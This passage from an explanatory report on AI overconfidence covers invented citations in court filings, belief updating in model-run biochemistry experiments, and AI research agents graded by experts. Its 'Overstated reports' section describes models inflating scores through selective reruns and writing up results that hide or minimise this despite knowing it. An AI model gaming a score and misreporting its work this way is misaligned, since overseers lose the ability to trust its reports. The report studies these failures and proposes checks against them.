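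Accuracy fell partly because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more informative, but people might reasonably expect an AI model to know about films. The researchers also did not record whether people looked for the answers elsewhere, so the experiments show that people deferred to the advice but not how often they failed to check it. Lawyers have more at stake and a professional duty to check, but in the trial described earlier, wrong advice also made trained physicians' decisions worse.

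### Unchecked court filings

Court records show that some people fail to check what a language model tells them. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented, as Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since collected similar cases from around the world. His database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation.

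The number of cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and considers the total fairly small. More careful checking could also have contributed. Demir cites contrary evidence about the models, from a study in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best 2024 version of GPT-4o.

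When Demir consulted the database in October, 933 of its 2,203 cases involved a real authority that did not support the claim made for it. These errors are harder to catch than invented cases, because confirming that the authority exists does not reveal them.

A Delaware ruling of 13 November 2026, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows that checking can fail even after a warning. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a lawyer learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court imposed a personal penalty of $2,500. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

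In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI tool had invented.

Some states are responding with new rules. Demir reports that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address invented material. The state's bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations and quotations.

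These cases show that unchecked errors reach courts, but not how often. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out unnoticed errors, and nobody knows how many filings used AI and were properly checked. The records also do not show how confident the AI tool sounded.

John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students, and 53% said they checked AI answers only sometimes. Students who had repeatedly encountered invented citations reported checking more, averaging 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences may teach students to check, but students who check more will also discover more invented citations.

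Better tools could direct people to the answers that most need checking. Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with a decision model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, and accepted an answer only when the two agreed. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, but raised the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%. The tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary check, and in court it is usually far worse.

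### The weakest premise

The weakest premise is that models are overconfident on legal questions. The direct evidence comes from a pilot with one inexpensive model and 60 disputes, in which the prompt told the chatbots to act as a senior judge. The most accurate chatbot was not clearly overconfident. By contrast, Steyvers and colleagues showed experimentally, though not in law, that a model's wording changes readers' confidence, and court records show that some users fail to check the model's answers.

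Lawyers may rely too heavily on a language model even when it is well calibrated. Suppose a model is right about 80% of its legal answers and would report 80% confidence in each if asked. It is well calibrated, but a lawyer who reads only its fluent explanations may treat every answer as certain and file the wrong ones. Better calibration would help this lawyer only if the model also expressed its doubts and the lawyer could tell from them which answers to check.

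## Scientific research

A model doing research often has to judge its results before anyone knows the right answer. If it reads too much into its data, its beliefs are miscalibrated. If it reads the data correctly but claims more than it found, its beliefs may be well calibrated even though its report is misleading. These two faults call for different checks, so it matters which one a study has measured.

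### Choosing experiments in biochemistry

Akke and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven search problems from chemistry and biology. In one, a model looked for the best conditions for a chemical reaction by choosing among 4 bases, 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the catalyst), 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures. That makes 1,728 combinations. The model proposed five, received their results from a table of past experiments, and then proposed five more. After ten rounds it had tested about 3% of the combinations.

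The prompts came in three versions. One gave the real chemical names, another replaced them with labels such as "ligand 1" but kept the chemical properties, and the third disguised the problem with unrelated words such as makes of car. A model that kept relying on what it had learned in training should behave differently when the wording hides that the problem is about chemistry.

Knowing the chemistry gave the models an average advantage of about one round of experiments over the disguised version, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.2 to 2.6 rounds) includes zero. No version of the models clearly beat the average statistical method across the seven problems. These scores don't show how the models responded to data, so the researchers estimated the models' beliefs in two ways.

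The first estimate came from GPT-5-mini, which read the reasoning a model wrote in each round and gave each option a probability of belonging to the best combination. The second blended each option's share of the model's proposed experiments with an equal probability for every option. If all five proposals use the same one of 12 ligands, that ligand gets 6/17, or about 35%, and each of the others gets 1/17. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76, but they were not fully independent because GPT-5-mini also saw the model's output for the round.

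### Too much movement, and what could cause it

The researchers applied two tests to these beliefs, the martingale slope and excess movement. The slope is negative when high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. Excess movement is the movement in beliefs minus the accompanying fall in uncertainty. With several options, movement is the sum of the squared changes in their probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

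A model might start out split 50–50 between two solvents, move to 90–10 after one round, and return to 50–50 after the next. Each change contributes 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 of movement, for a total of 0.64. Its uncertainty is the same at the end as at the start, so all 0.64 is excess movement. A rational reasoner will sometimes reverse itself like this, but its excess movement should average zero.

The slope was negative and excess movement was positive at every step, in all three versions of the prompt. According to Akke and colleagues, every model overreacted on every problem they analysed. They left out the metal-catalyst problem because beliefs about it were too hard to measure. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in an average later round.

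Measurement noise would produce the same signs in both tests, so the researchers corrected for it. Their correction to excess movement estimates noise from how often one change reverses the previous one. Real overreaction also causes reversals, so the correction may remove some of the effect the test is meant to detect.

Errors that last for more than one round could still bias the corrected slope. In the earlier example, beliefs had a standard deviation of 20 points and reading errors had one of 10. If the correlation between errors were 0.5 from one round to the next and halved with each further round, a rational reasoner's corrected slope would be about −0.06 instead of zero. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the correction does not rule it out.

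Overconfidence in the earlier belief could also produce these signs. Suppose a model gives 80% to options that are best only half the time. As evidence arrives, perfect updating will lower those beliefs by 30 points on average, and the slope will be negative. The tests can't distinguish between a model that gave the new data too much weight and one that was too sure beforehand. The large first movement fits either explanation. In later rounds, though, the earlier belief is already based on a few experiments, so overconfidence in it would mean the model had read too much into those results.

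### Strong reactions and narrow searches

These results count against the claim that models simply ignore contrary evidence. Akke and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues, in which open models searched no worse when their experimental results were randomly shuffled. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to feedback. But models in the biochemistry study tended to propose combinations close to those already listed in the prompt. Shuffling the results doesn't change which combinations are listed, so a model could react strongly to each result and still propose much the same combinations.

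To test this explanation, the researchers removed the list of past experiments and let the models learn from the data only through a statistical tool. The models then chose uncertain options about as often as a standard exploratory method does. Telling a model to explore had no effect alone. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning, but without the tool, a stronger intention to explore did not lead to more novel proposals.

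A model can respond too strongly to evidence and still keep a mistaken belief because it never runs the experiment that would refute it. For example, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand in one problem. This would look much like a failure to update on evidence.

The entrenchment that He and colleagues found in forecasting and paper review arose while models reasoned without new data, so it is compatible with the biochemistry result. That result comes from only six problems, all with small budgets and simulated experiments.

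### Two papers that experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on less structured research. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

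They rejected both papers. The first, on the personas that language models can adopt, scored 2 out of 6. David Africa objected that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied, used a small and poorly justified training set, and relied on a possibly circular measure. The second, which looked for a way to detect when the data given to a model for tables had changed in character, scored 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal from inside the model would work because the few it had tried failed.

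Both reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small tests on artificial data. On the second question, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first fourteen hours. Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after that. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats.

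The agents thus gave up good ideas on weak evidence and then kept a weak idea despite repeated criticism. The first mistake resembles the overreaction in the biochemistry study. The second looks like clinging to a failing idea, but the task required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have encouraged them to continue. A shortage of money doesn't explain their behavior, since both agents spent less than half their model budget. The researchers disagree about whether the agents were locked into their beliefs or lacked creativity.

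It is also unclear how overconfident the agents were about their papers. Their own review system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it usually gave a "weak reject", a milder verdict than the experts gave. But both papers were poor, so a system that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate. Nguyen's criticism is better evidence of overconfidence because it concerns a conclusion that went far beyond what the agent tested.

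A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems. However, the study covers only two questions, the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and no person attempted the same task in six days.

### Overstated reports

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

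Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky variation. If a method leaves the average score unchanged but individual runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also overstated the novelty of their methods.

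This is poor evidence of miscalibration, because the models' working shows that both recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If that working reflects what the models believed, they judged the reruns correctly and misled the reader anyway, so better calibration would not have fixed their reports. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps because their agents were writing for reviewers and had no single score to raise.

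Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. In another case of giving up too soon, Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several negative experiments, although it was known to work.

The group's other evaluation tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard expected of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the six models in a later round met that standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* On research tasks, models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

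That preference resembles overplacement, since the models ranked their own work too highly against other people's. But it may also arise because a model that favours certain features will both write them and reward them. Neither evaluation compared stated probabilities with outcomes, and nor did *ResearchGym*, which lists "overconfidence in weak hypotheses" among the failures of a GPT-5 agent that improved on existing methods in only 1 of 15 evaluations. *ResearchGym* uses the phrase to describe the agent's behaviour and did not measure its confidence.

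### Predicting success before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* compares predictions with outcomes on 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. Programming is only part of research, but nobody appears to have published similar figures for whole research projects.

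| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the work | At 50% | At 75% | After the work | AUROC before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 0.62 / 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 0.53 / 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 0.64 / 0.55 |

Before the work started, Gemini's confidence estimates averaged 99%. All three models grew less confident as they watched the work, and by the last of the three checks Claude was underconfident by 10 points. Confidence fell by nearly the same amount in successful and unsuccessful attempts, so the drop was little evidence that the models had noticed problems and barely helped predict which attempts would fail.

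Estimates were much higher again for the finished code. The estimates came from separate copies with different information, so no single copy had revised its estimate. One plausible explanation is that tidy, coherent code reassures a reviewer more than a half-finished attempt does. Discrimination was slightly better before the work than after it in all three models, though each difference could be due to chance. The copies were assessing another agent's code, so the overconfidence can't come simply from the prompt presenting the work as their own.

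*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that act in a physical or simulated environment. The models first predicted almost complete success, then lowered their forecasts towards the actual result as they worked. Their judgements after the task were more accurate than their forecasts, but their confidence also rose, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was still between 9% and 35%. Success may be easier to judge in these tasks than in programming, because an agent can observe whether it has moved an object, whereas a programmer may not know which hidden test the code will fail.

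### Checks that the evidence supports

Researchers can ask an agent for its chance of success before each task and compare the answer with the outcome. A gap between estimated and actual success rates as large as GPT-5.2-Codex's would show up quickly. If an agent's 73% estimates were calibrated, it would succeed on three or fewer of ten independent tasks less than 1% of the time. Researchers could then correct future estimates with Platt scaling, which reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. They would know the overall failure rate but still couldn't tell which individual results to distrust.

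A separate reviewer helps most if its job is to find faults. Asking for bugs instead of a general verdict reduced Claude's ECE from 0.37 to 0.24 and raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, although the AUROC gain could be due to chance. Asking for bugs also roughly doubled the cost of each review. Models were overconfident about one another's code as well, so using a different company's model as the reviewer is not enough. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

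Automated review of whole papers has a similar weakness. According to *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, while an automated reviewer from Stanford scored them only 0.25 points higher. This comparison is biased towards the human reviewers, because their scores help decide which papers a conference accepts. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave the lenient Stanford reviewer too much weight, even when stricter reviewers disagreed.

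Those agents also received sound criticism and failed to act on it, so a reviewer needs the authority to stop or restart a project. The remedy for inflated scores is to set the number of training runs in advance, require a record of every run, and repeat the winning method on fresh runs. A person may still have to read the working, since that is where Owen and Bye found the evidence about reruns. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team behind the two rejected papers spent more than a hundred hours reading its agents' logs.
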